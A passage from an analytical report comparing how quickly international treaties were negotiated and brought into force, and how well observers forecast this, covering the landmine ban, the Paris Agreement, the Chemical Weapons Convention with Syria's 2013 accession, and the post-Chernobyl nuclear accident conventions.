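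Forecasts of the number of signatures were too low. At the end of the Oslo conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reported estimates of between 70 and just over 100. Naidoo and McMillin still expected 70 to 100 in November, after the ICBL had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The week before the ceremony, Axworthy told the Senate of Canada to expect "some 100-plus nations". The total was 122, which was a surprise but not an enormous one. In a later speech published by Human Rights Watch, a leading campaigner recalled hoping only that the 89 states that had adopted the text would sign it, and credited the Nobel Prize with the additional signatures.

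By the summer of 1997, few people following the talks would have been surprised by a treaty that year, because 97 governments had publicly promised one. The outcome had been uncertain in October 1996, but records from that month contain too little evidence to show how unlikely most diplomats thought a treaty was.

### How the negotiators moved so quickly

The sponsors wanted a process that was "open to all, but hostage to no-one", a phrase that Naidoo and McMillin quote. Any government could attend, but most of those that came to negotiate already wanted a ban. At Oslo there were 90 full participants and 32 observers. Russia, India and China did not take part in the negotiations, though Russia and India had been central to the CCW talks.

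The rules at Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote, but the possibility of one changed the bargaining. African states made up about a third of the participants, and many of them had mines in their soil. Together they could stop any concession from getting two thirds. According to Velin, the United States withdrew its demands because it knew it would lose a vote. Under consensus rules, it could have blocked the treaty.

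A total ban was also easier to write than a set of limits because the negotiators did not have to decide which mines were safe enough, how long a mine could stay active or where armies could lay it. The Austrian draft had 20 articles and filled fewer than ten pages, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention runs to 172 pages. The text could be this simple only because it left out anti-tank mines, including those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. Many governments would have left the talks if the ban had covered these. Goose objected that such mines are about as dangerous to civilians as the ones the treaty prohibits.

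Some of the worst disputes were over verification. Germany wanted a system with real powers, while Mexico thought verification impractical and out of place in a humanitarian treaty. After the Bonn meeting, Austria removed the words "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection" from its draft. Under the final text, states report each year on their own stocks and minefields. If one state doubts another's compliance, a majority of the parties can send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days.

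One negotiator defended the treaty's limited inspections to Wurst, arguing that a few hundred hidden mines matter much less than a secret nuclear test. Velin quotes a diplomat who said that mine factories can be small and stockpiles are easy to hide. Tougher inspections would therefore have delayed the treaty and might not have caught many violations.

The hardest choice concerned the United States, which joined the talks only two weeks before they opened. In a statement carried by International Information Programs (1997), a US government information service, the White House said it looked forward to signing in December. But it wanted to continue using mines in Korea and to keep about a million self-destructing mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. It also wanted a right to withdraw if attacked and a long delay before the ban applied, which Garamone (1997), in *U.S. Will Not Sign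 Land Mine Ban*, put at nine years.

American negotiators tried to reclassify the anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines as devices that protected the anti-tank mines. One delegate compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Canada's prime minister telephoned President Clinton to suggest dropping every demand except the delay. The conference gave the Americans an extra 24 hours, but they could not get enough support. On 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

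Delegates refused the exceptions partly because they did not expect a weaker text to bring in Russia or China. In effect, they put a strict ban ahead of the participation of the largest military powers. Many signatories gave up little by accepting the ban. The Los Angeles Times noted that Canada had last laid mines in the Korean War and had little to lose. A Red Cross study, endorsed by 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries, had concluded that mines had limited military value. States that expected to need mines in a future war mostly did not join.

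### Results inside and outside the treaty

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's research project, counts 94 parties that have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by well over a decade. By 2017 the treaty also bound 34 of the 50 states that had ever produced anti-personnel mines, according to its secretariat.

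Clearing mines from the ground has been slower. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five completed the work after that. Of the 32 parties with clearance deadlines still running in 2025, 26 had been clearing mines for at least 20 years. Velin had predicted in 1997 that badly mined countries would be unable to meet the ten-year limit. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

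Casualties appear to have fallen sharply since the 1990s, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 26,000 a year cited in 1996 was a rough estimate. Landmine Monitor counts only recorded casualties, so it misses some victims, and it includes people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs. It recorded 6,279 casualties in 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported a total of 6,929 for 2025, the highest since 2020.

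Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891, followed by Syria, with 1,602. Myanmar has never joined the treaty, and both its army and the groups fighting it lay mines. Syria's increase came largely from civilians returning to mined land after the Assad government fell. Improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. Armed groups often make these mines themselves, and a treaty between states has limited influence over those groups.

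The legal trade in mines had already shrunk before governments adopted the ban. The United States exported 4.4 million mines between 1969 and 1992, then stopped. By mid-1997 more than 50 countries had suspended exports, and even Russia had halted sales of mines that do not self-destruct. The treaty probably helped make these decisions last, but the restraint has since weakened. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and Iran has recently advertised mines for export.

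For years, some states outside the treaty acted as if part of the ban applied to them. The treaty's secretariat wrote in 2017 that new use was rare, and Global Rift says even the major holdouts largely avoided using the weapon. But Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022, and Landmine Monitor also reports use by Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. It still lists twelve states outside the treaty as producers, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea.

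The treaty's members destroyed tens of millions of mines that might otherwise have been laid or sold, so Lavrov was wrong to call a treaty without the major producers senseless. But he had identified its main weakness, which was that it could not stop a powerful neighbour from using mines. Some members eventually decided they could no longer accept that disadvantage.

### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

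Until 2025 no state had left the treaty. That spring Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced within about a month that they would (Axworthy and Arbour 2025). All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the security situation in their region. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Finland's reservations dated back to the Oslo conference, which it attended only as an observer and where it asked for much more time to destroy stockpiles than the drafters had proposed.

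Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow it. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines.

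The drafters included the wartime clause to keep states from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. The clause may also have given governments that feared an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace.

Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, so membership has fallen only slightly, to 162 parties in November 2026, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The loss is greater than that figure suggests because the five states that left share a region where a future war could involve large-scale mine-laying. Membership therefore constrained them more than it would have constrained a state with no military use for mines.

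### Cluster munitions

In October 1996, before Austria had circulated a first draft of the landmine treaty, Wurst told campaigners that cluster bombs should be banned next. These weapons scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and some explode only later, when a civilian disturbs them. Norway began talks on a ban in February 2007, again outside the CCW, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. MAG says the landmine ban inspired the convention.

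The second ban, on cluster munitions, weakens the argument that the Ottawa Process succeeded only because of unique circumstances. Willing states again wrote a prohibition in little more than a year, and the United States, Russia and China again stayed out. The ban is therefore a much narrower precedent than a treaty those powers had to join would be. It has since come under similar pressure. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported in August that threats of new procurement and proliferation had emerged.

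## The race to bring the Paris Agreement into force

The landmine and cluster munition bans could take effect without the largest military powers, but a climate agreement would have achieved little without the largest polluters. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement therefore made its entry into force depend on members' emissions as well as their number. It still took effect less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, had taken more than seven years.

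Governments adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015 under the UN climate convention of 1992. They aimed to keep global temperatures well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and within 1.5°C if possible. Each country must submit a plan to limit its emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it with a more ambitious one every five years. Each country decides what its plan contains.

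### The double threshold

The agreement would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties to the convention, accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Parties joined by depositing a ratification or an equivalent document with the UN Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Entry into force* (2016).

Governments fixed each country's share of emissions in advance. UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* lists these shares, based on the latest figures each country had reported by the day of adoption, some of which were old. China's 20.09% came from 2005 and India's 4.10% from 2000, while the United States' 17.89% came from 2013. Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’*, pointed out that China and the United States together produced about 42% of emissions by 2014, compared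 with 38% on the list. Current data would have made the 55% threshold for entry into force easier to reach.

No single state could block the agreement, whereas any one of the listed states can block the test ban treaty. Countries other than China and the United States accounted for 62% of emissions, so the agreement could have taken effect without those two, but only if almost all the others had joined. Without Russia as well, the remaining share would have been 54.5%, which was too low for the agreement to take effect.

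### How the total was reached

On 22 April 2016, the first day they could, 175 parties signed the agreement and 15 of them ratified it. Most of the 15 were small island states with negligible emissions. The number of countries that had joined then rose much faster than their share of global emissions until 3 September, when the United States and China both joined. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, travelled to Hangzhou, China, to receive their documents (Harvey, 2016, *U.S., China Formally Join Paris Agreement*).

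Adding up the official shares of the countries that had joined gives these totals:

| Date in 2016 | New members | Parties | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About August | mostly small states | 22 | 1.1% |
| 3 September | China and the United States | 26 | 39.1% |
| 21 September | 31 countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina | 60 | 47.8% |
| 2 October | India | 62 | 51.9% |
| 5 October | the European Union (EU), seven of its member states, Canada, Bolivia and Nepal | 74 | 58.8% |

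After the ceremony on 21 September the agreement was still about seven percentage points short, and the remaining large emitters looked unlikely to ratify soon. India had opposed putting a ratification deadline in that month's G20 summit communiqué. Russia had said it would not hurry to catch up with others, and it did not. Yeo reported a widespread view that the EU faced too many bureaucratic obstacles to ratify quickly.

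India ratified anyway, and the EU shortened its procedure. Environment ministers held an extraordinary meeting on 30 September, according to IDDRI's *From here to where?*, and the European Parliament approved ratification on 4 October. The next day, the EU deposited its documents together with the seven members that had completed their own procedures, without waiting for the other 21. Only those seven countries' emissions counted towards the threshold, so the EU contributed 4.57 percentage points of a possible 12.08.

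The agreement needed both India and the EU to pass the 55% emissions threshold on 5 October. The total would have been 54.7% without India and just over 54% without the seven EU members. Cage (2016) had explained in *Paris Agreement Ratification Update* that governments had to reach the threshold by 7 October for the agreement to be in force when the annual climate conference opened in Marrakesh on 7 November. They did so with two days to spare, and the agreement took effect on 4 November.

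### Who expected what

The 2020 date, which people often cite as the original forecast, began as part of the plan. Until the penultimate draft, the text had no option for an earlier start. Late in the Paris talks, negotiators removed the references to 2020, which made a much earlier date legally possible. Climate Analytics' *The spirit of Paris* noted in September 2016 that many people still assumed the agreement would not operate until 2020.

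Christiana Figueres, who ran the convention's secretariat, made the clearest individual forecast. "I think we will have [it] in effect by 2018," she told an audience at Imperial College London in April 2016, as the journalist Ed King reported. UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*, a legal note her staff wrote the same month, was more cautious. It said that nobody could predict the date, but that it was "conceivable" the agreement would take effect before 2020.

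CAN Europe (2016), a coalition of climate groups, was worried about the EU in particular. On 19 April it pointed out that Poland and Italy had still not approved the EU's previous climate ratification after 40 months. A similar delay would keep the EU out of the Paris Agreement until at least 2019.

Expectations changed quickly after that. On signing day, France's president hoped the EU would ratify by the end of the year, according to IISD's *Daily report for 22 April 2016* (2016). By about August, the research institute Climate Analytics was projecting that countries with 59.88% of emissions would join by the end of December, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Paris Agreement Likely to Enter into Force by Year’s End, Analysis Suggests*.

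| When | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | UNFCCC lawyers | "conceivable" before 2020 | In force in November 2016, but the lawyers gave no date or probability |
| April 2016 | Figueres, in King | in force by 2018 | At least a year before 2018 |
| 19 April 2016 | CAN Europe | EU outside until at least 2019, if it repeated its last delay | EU joined more than two years before 2019 |
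| About August 2016 | Climate Analytics, in ExchangeMonitor | in force by January 2017 | About two months before that limit |
| 21 September 2016 | Cage | threshold "highly likely" by 7 October | Threshold met on 5 October |

This is the best-documented forecast error among the main cases. Figueres named a stage and a date, knew governments' plans in detail and wanted the agreement to succeed. If 2018 was her best guess, she was still too cautious. Her forecast was correct if read literally, though, because "by 2018" includes 2016.

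How surprising the timing was depends heavily on when the forecast was made. The German Environment Ministry's *Paris Agreement enters into force on 4 November* (2016) said the agreement was taking effect four years earlier than originally expected. In *Paris Agreement entry into force*, written two weeks after governments crossed the threshold, the barrister Frances Lawson (2016) recalled that the "best estimate" for crossing it had been the end of 2016. They can both be right, because the ministry compared the outcome with the original plan and Lawson compared it with much later forecasts.

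Observers had good reason to revise their forecasts during the spring. By the time Figueres spoke, the United States, China and India had all indicated that they would join in 2016, which would take the agreement most of the way to the 55% threshold. The large errors therefore came mainly from people who kept to the 2020 plan or doubted that governments would do what they had announced.

Climate Analytics came close on the total but was wrong about which countries would make it up. Its projection left out the EU, and also India, whose pledge it considered too unclear. It counted instead on Japan, Australia and Indonesia, none of which had joined by 5 October. Many combinations of countries could reach 55%, so a forecaster could misjudge several countries and still get the year right.

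### Why governments hurried

President Obama's administration joined through an executive agreement, which does not require the Senate's approval as a new treaty would (LSE, 2016). This was easier because the Paris Agreement let countries choose their own emissions targets. They had to submit the targets and report on them, but had no legal duty under the agreement to meet them. Many governments could therefore join before passing new laws to cut emissions.

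The American election on 8 November gave supporters of the agreement a deadline. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, had promised to withdraw the United States. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the notice takes effect a year later. If the agreement was in force before Trump took office, he could not formally withdraw the country for almost his entire term. Analysts quoted by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, thought the threat of his victory had spurred a rush to ratify.

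Trump's candidacy explains the rush to join in autumn 2016 better than it explains the commitments made that spring. The United States and China had announced their plans to join that year before the Republicans nominated him. His candidacy may have made the EU and others more willing to hurry to supply the last few percentage points of global emissions needed for the agreement to take effect, but they also had another reason to do so.

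Only countries that had joined the agreement could take decisions at the first meeting of the parties in Marrakesh, where work on the detailed rules was due to continue. The rest could attend as observers, according to the United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016). This was particularly awkward for the EU, which considered itself a leader on climate. CAN Europe had warned in April that the EU might have to watch while others wrote the rules.

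Hood (2016), in *Climate treaty ratified in race against the clock*, attributed the speed mainly to a growing sense of urgency about climate change after a run of record temperatures. Urgency probably made governments willing to join, but it had been building for years and cannot explain why 31 countries joined on the same September day. Ban had organised a ceremony that day to bring in more members. The joint American and Chinese step had also made the threshold look reachable, which gave each remaining country more reason to join.

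### Unfinished rules and later emissions

The early start created a problem for the officials writing the rules. Countries had expected to have until 2020 to settle more than 100 rules and procedures, including how to report emissions and verify cuts. A working group had started work only in May 2016 and was supposed to finish by the first meeting of the parties, which was now due in November. Countries that had not yet ratified feared that the others would decide without them. The French and Moroccan governments, as hosts of the 2015 and 2016 conferences, suggested suspending the meeting soon after it opened so that every country could keep negotiating.

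Governments adopted most of the rules in 2018 and completed them in November 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will the 26th UN Climate Change Conference of the Parties (COP26) announce* (2021), a question on a forecasting site. That was five years after the agreement took effect. Governments had brought that date forward by more than three years, but the practical work took longer than the original plan had allowed.

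The early date did not bring forward the first national targets either, since these applied only from 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *COP31 in Turkey* (2026) reports that the world was on course for 3.7 to 4.8°C of warming by 2100 in 2015, and that current policies would now lead to about 2.8°C. It attributes the improvement to policy changes and the growth of clean energy, including a more than tenfold increase in solar capacity. The agreement may have encouraged some of those policies, but these figures are no evidence that emissions would be higher now if it had started in 2020.

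Governments still disagree about what to do next. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. But about 80 countries signed a separate, voluntary target for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035.

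### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

After Trump won the 2016 election, the withdrawal clause worked as the agreement's supporters had hoped. In 2017 his administration told the UN that the United States would leave as soon as it was eligible, according to a notice from the United Nations (2017). The administration gave formal notice on 4 November 2019, exactly three years after the agreement took effect, and the United States left a year later. It rejoined on 20 January 2021, the day President Biden took office, according to the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The clause kept the United States formally in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but could not make his administration cut emissions.

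The second US withdrawal took only a year. The three-year bar on giving notice had expired in February 2024, so Trump could give notice as soon as he returned to office. He did so on 27 January 2025, with effect from 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The president's power to join without the Senate had made the fast start possible, and it also let each later president reverse his predecessor's decision.

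The United States may find it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement next time. On 27 February 2026 it also gave notice that it was leaving the parent climate convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would first have to bring the country back into the convention.

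The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, Schonhardt (2026) reported in *So long, Paris*. Of the convention's 198 parties, 194 are parties to the agreement, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*.

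## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria's accession

The Paris Agreement took effect within a year of its adoption, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took 24 years to negotiate and almost five more to enter into force. The two countries with the largest stockpiles then missed their deadlines for destroying them. But states joined the convention in large numbers once it opened for signature. In September 2013, Syria agreed to join within days of the American secretary of state saying that Syria's president would not give up his chemical weapons.

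The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects members' stocks and chemical industries. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of these weapons in war, and many major powers had reserved the right to retaliate with them.

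### Twenty-four years of talks

The disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda in August 1968. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. Many governments thought biological weapons had little military value and that a ban would not need elaborate inspections. Chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale in the First World War, did have military value, and a ban on them would need such inspections.

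Inspections were the main obstacle. Western governments insisted on them, while the Soviet Union and its allies regarded them as a cover for spying. Delegations submitted about 60 working papers between 1972 and 1978 but never set up a formal negotiating group, according to Kenyon in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*. Separate US-Soviet talks ended in 1980 without the joint proposal the two countries had promised.

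In March 1984 the UN confirmed that chemical weapons had killed people in the Iran-Iraq War. The next month Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty that included short-notice inspections. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but in August 1987 its foreign minister accepted inspections with no right of refusal, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

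Few people had expected the Soviet concession. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Chemical Weapons Convention* (December 1987) reported that many analysts had thought the United States was demanding inspections to prevent any agreement. Some American officials had supported the demand because they were sure the Soviets would refuse. The newsletter named none of these people, but it recorded their views only four months after the concession, so it is moderate evidence of a positive surprise.

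The same newsletter then made the opposite mistake, predicting that governments could have a signed convention "within a year or two" if progress continued at its recent pace. They took just over five years. The Soviet concession had removed the largest obstacle, but it also forced Western governments to consider what inspectors might see in their own countries. American officials worried about secret military programmes such as the stealth aircraft. In December 1990, *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), an article by an adviser to the British delegation, still described the scope of these inspections as a particular difficulty.

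The end of the Cold War helped settle the remaining disputes. In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cut their countries' chemical weapons stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. France and the United States had wanted to keep some weapons for retaliation until every state with chemical weapons had joined the convention. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which American troops had faced an Iraqi army with chemical weapons, Bush dropped this demand.

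Australia proposed a compromise text in March 1992, and the German chairman of the talks followed with a complete draft in June. The conference adopted the final text on 3 September. Bush had repeatedly called for an agreement that year, so the last stage of the talks finished on time.

| Counting from | To adoption, September 1992 | To entry into force, April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons put on the Geneva agenda, August 1968 | 24 years | almost 29 years |
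| Mandate to negotiate a treaty text, 1984 | about 8 years | about 13 years |
| Soviet acceptance of mandatory inspections, August 1987 | 5 years | almost 10 years |
| Opening for signature, January 1993 | – | just over 4 years |

The negotiations were not fast by any of these starting dates. Even counting from the Soviet concession, the text took more than six times as long to negotiate as the Montreal Protocol did from the start of formal talks.

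### How the inspections work

A new member must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days. Inspectors check the declaration, seal the stocks and stay on site while the state destroys them. Governments accepted this part of the convention fairly easily because it affected only sites controlled by states with chemical weapons.

Many chemicals used to make weapons also have peaceful uses, which made the chemical industry harder to inspect. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas and also a solvent in printing ink. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a newly invented poison is covered unless it is intended for a permitted use. It also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists. The strictest controls apply to those with almost no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, and the lightest to those that industry uses in bulk.

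Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspectors must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of arriving in the country. They then negotiate with the host over what they may see inside. The host may cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets, but not to hide a violation.

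In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists listed the legal problems of inspecting private companies among the unresolved issues, but noted that senior industry representatives had indicated support. Kenyon writes that industry leaders decided early on that opposing the treaty would look bad. Negotiators consulted them regularly, wrote strict confidentiality rules and limited the number of routine inspections.

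The companies did consent, but some governments were slow to pass the necessary laws. Two years after the convention took effect, the United States still had not sent the OPCW any declarations about its private chemical industry. Inspectors therefore could not visit American chemical companies, which made companies elsewhere less willing to keep accepting inspections.

### Ratification and the Senate vote

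In January 1993, 130 states signed the convention within two days, according to ADST. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature, to give officials time to set up the OPCW. It could therefore have taken effect in January 1995, but Hungary did not become the 65th state to ratify until 31 October 1996. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than two years after the earliest possible date.

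The threshold did not require any particular state to ratify, so the convention could have taken effect without the United States and Russia. They were the only countries that admitted to having chemical weapons. The United States had more than 30,000 tonnes and Russia about 40,000. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, noted that two weeks before entry into force, neither country had ratified.

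President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, and it remained there for more than three years. Opponents doubted that it would stop anyone who wanted chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the treaty "an illusory search for a panacea". It cited Italy, which had joined the Geneva Protocol and then used poison gas in Ethiopia.

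SIPRI expected the US Senate to vote on the convention in April 1997 despite strong opposition, but did not forecast the result. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect.

The starting date gave undecided governments a reason to hurry. Members would elect the first Executive Council in May, and only their citizens could work as inspectors. After three years, members would also have to stop trading some chemicals with non-members. Ratifications rose from 74 on 15 April to 87 on 29 April.

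Russia missed the convention's starting date but ratified in November 1997. SIPRI had been more concerned about whether Russia could pay to destroy its chemical weapons. Russian officials wanted other countries to cover at least 35 to 50% of the cost, which was usually put at $3.3 to $5 billion. Those who doubted that Russia would join were proved wrong within seven months, but the concern about money was justified.

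Membership has since more than doubled, to 193 states. The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty* notes that no other treaty limiting a particular type of weapon has as many members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, as does Israel, which has signed but not ratified.

### Missed deadlines for destroying the weapons

Members had ten years from the convention's entry into force to destroy their stockpiles, which gave the original members until April 2007. The OPCW could allow up to five more years in exceptional cases. The United States and Russia both needed the extension and missed the new deadline of April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than 16 years after the original deadline.

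Some of the reasons were clear from the start. In 1997 SIPRI reported that the Russian government had failed to release money set aside for destruction, and that local authorities opposed its plans. In the United States, some groups objected to burning the weapons, and Congress had ordered the army to study other methods. American law at the time required destruction to be finished by 2004.

Forecasters also expected the second delay. *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Arms Control Association, 2008) discussed what members should do if the United States and Russia violated the 2012 deadline. An American official replied that it was too early to address the question formally. Both countries eventually destroyed everything they had declared, under OPCW inspection, so they met the main obligation, but late.

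### Syria joins in September 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Syria was then in its third year of civil war and had not joined the convention. On 30 August US Secretary of State John Kerry said there was clear evidence that President Bashar al-Assad's government was responsible. American missile strikes seemed likely within days, according to GBH's *Kerry says Assad, a 'thug and murderer,' was behind attack* (2013). President Obama then asked Congress to authorise them.

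At a press conference in London on 9 September, a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to prevent a strike. Kerry said he could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week and allow a full accounting of them. "But he isn't about to do it, and it can't be done, obviously," he added, according to a transcript in PBS NewsHour's *Russia, UN back call for Syria to hand over chemical weapon*.

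The State Department said Kerry had been making a rhetorical point about the "impossibility and unlikelihood" of a handover, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kerry's request that Assad turn in chemical weapons was rhetorical*. But Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. He said he did not know whether Syria would agree (Common Dreams, 2013).

On 12 September Syria's ambassador to the UN announced that his government had submitted the documents needed to join the convention. Kerry was in Geneva that day for talks with Lavrov and told Syrian opposition leaders that he was starting "from a position of skepticism". Good Morning America's *John Kerry rejects Syria's demand* reported that another American official called a deal "doable, but difficult and complicated".

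Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework on 14 September, five days after the London press conference. It required Syria to list its chemical weapons within a week and eliminate them by the middle of 2014. The UN Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September, and the convention took effect for Syria on 14 October. The last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014. Most were destroyed abroad or at sea that year, and the rest by January 2016.

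This is one of the clearest positive surprises among the main cases. Kerry ruled out a specific event within a specific period. He was arguing for a military strike, so his remark was not a careful estimate, but even the officials who went to Geneva were unsure of a deal two days before they reached one.

Assad denied that American threats had influenced him, according to WVTF's *U.S. threats did not influence his decision, Assad says* (2013). This is hard to believe, because PBS NewsHour's *Syria pledges to give up chemical arms* reported that he wanted the United States to drop the threat of force in return for giving up his chemical weapons. The United States might not have carried out the threat, since Congress looked likely to refuse Obama's request to authorize force. But Russia, Assad's most powerful ally, was also pressing him to accept the deal.

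Syria could also join quickly because governments had already negotiated the convention's rules and the OPCW had 16 years of experience with inspections. Kerry and Lavrov had to agree on a timetable for one country rather than negotiate a new treaty.

### What Syria had hidden

Assad did hand over weapons, which Kerry had said he would not do, but Kerry was right to doubt that he would allow a full accounting. From 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Assad's government had listed 26 sites, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syrian forces also used chemical weapons again after Syria joined the convention. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state.

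Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By then the government had supported 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. France told the Security Council that the discovery was only beginning to show how much Assad had hidden.

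The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons. Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such work there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). It announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, Shatta reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). The world's declared stockpiles were gone when the United States finished destroying its own in 2023, but these weapons were still in Syria.

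## Agreements reached within months of a disaster or crisis

Governments have occasionally written new treaties within months of a disaster or crisis. They agreed on two conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In both cases, negotiators finished quickly partly because they left out what they disagreed about most. Syria joined an existing treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, even sooner, becoming a member less than eight weeks after the Ghouta attack.

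### Two conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI. No global treaty required governments to warn their neighbours of such an accident.

On 21 May 1986, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety guidelines and inspects nuclear sites, decided to convene a group to draft agreements. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and approved two texts by consensus on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September.

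The Convention on Early Notification needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and three gave it on the day it opened for signature. It took effect a month later, on 27 October 1986, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Convention on Assistance followed in February 1987.

The Option Space argues that governments could hardly have moved this fast without the IAEA. The Soviet Union and Western countries already belonged to it, so they didn't need to agree on a host, and its staff included nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. The agency also had non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance, which it later published alongside the drafts. The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals had a similar head start.

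The new duties were narrow, and neither convention required any country to make its reactors safer. If an accident may affect other countries, the notification convention requires a state to tell them immediately what happened, when and where. The state must then send them information that helps them protect people, such as the amount of radioactive material released and the weather forecast. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state can ask others for help, but each of them decides whether to give it and on what terms.

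Even the duty to warn applies only if radiation has crossed a border, or may do so, and could be significant for safety in another state. Italy's expert objected that the government responsible for the accident would make that judgement. The Swiss expert noted that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. A state can also opt out of the procedures for settling disputes.

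The hardest argument was over whether the duty to report should cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted it to, and the American expert had instructions to oppose this until the day before the talks ended. The delegations compromised on an article under which states "may" report other accidents. China, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union indicated that they would do so voluntarily. Sweden accepted the arrangement "only with the greatest reluctance".

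Sweden's expert nevertheless called the result a success "greater than anyone could have expected". He was congratulating colleagues on a text they had just finished, so his remark is weak evidence of what people had thought possible in May. Argentina's expert found it worrying that so few states could bring the conventions into force. The notification convention has since grown to 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

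### The partial test ban of 1963

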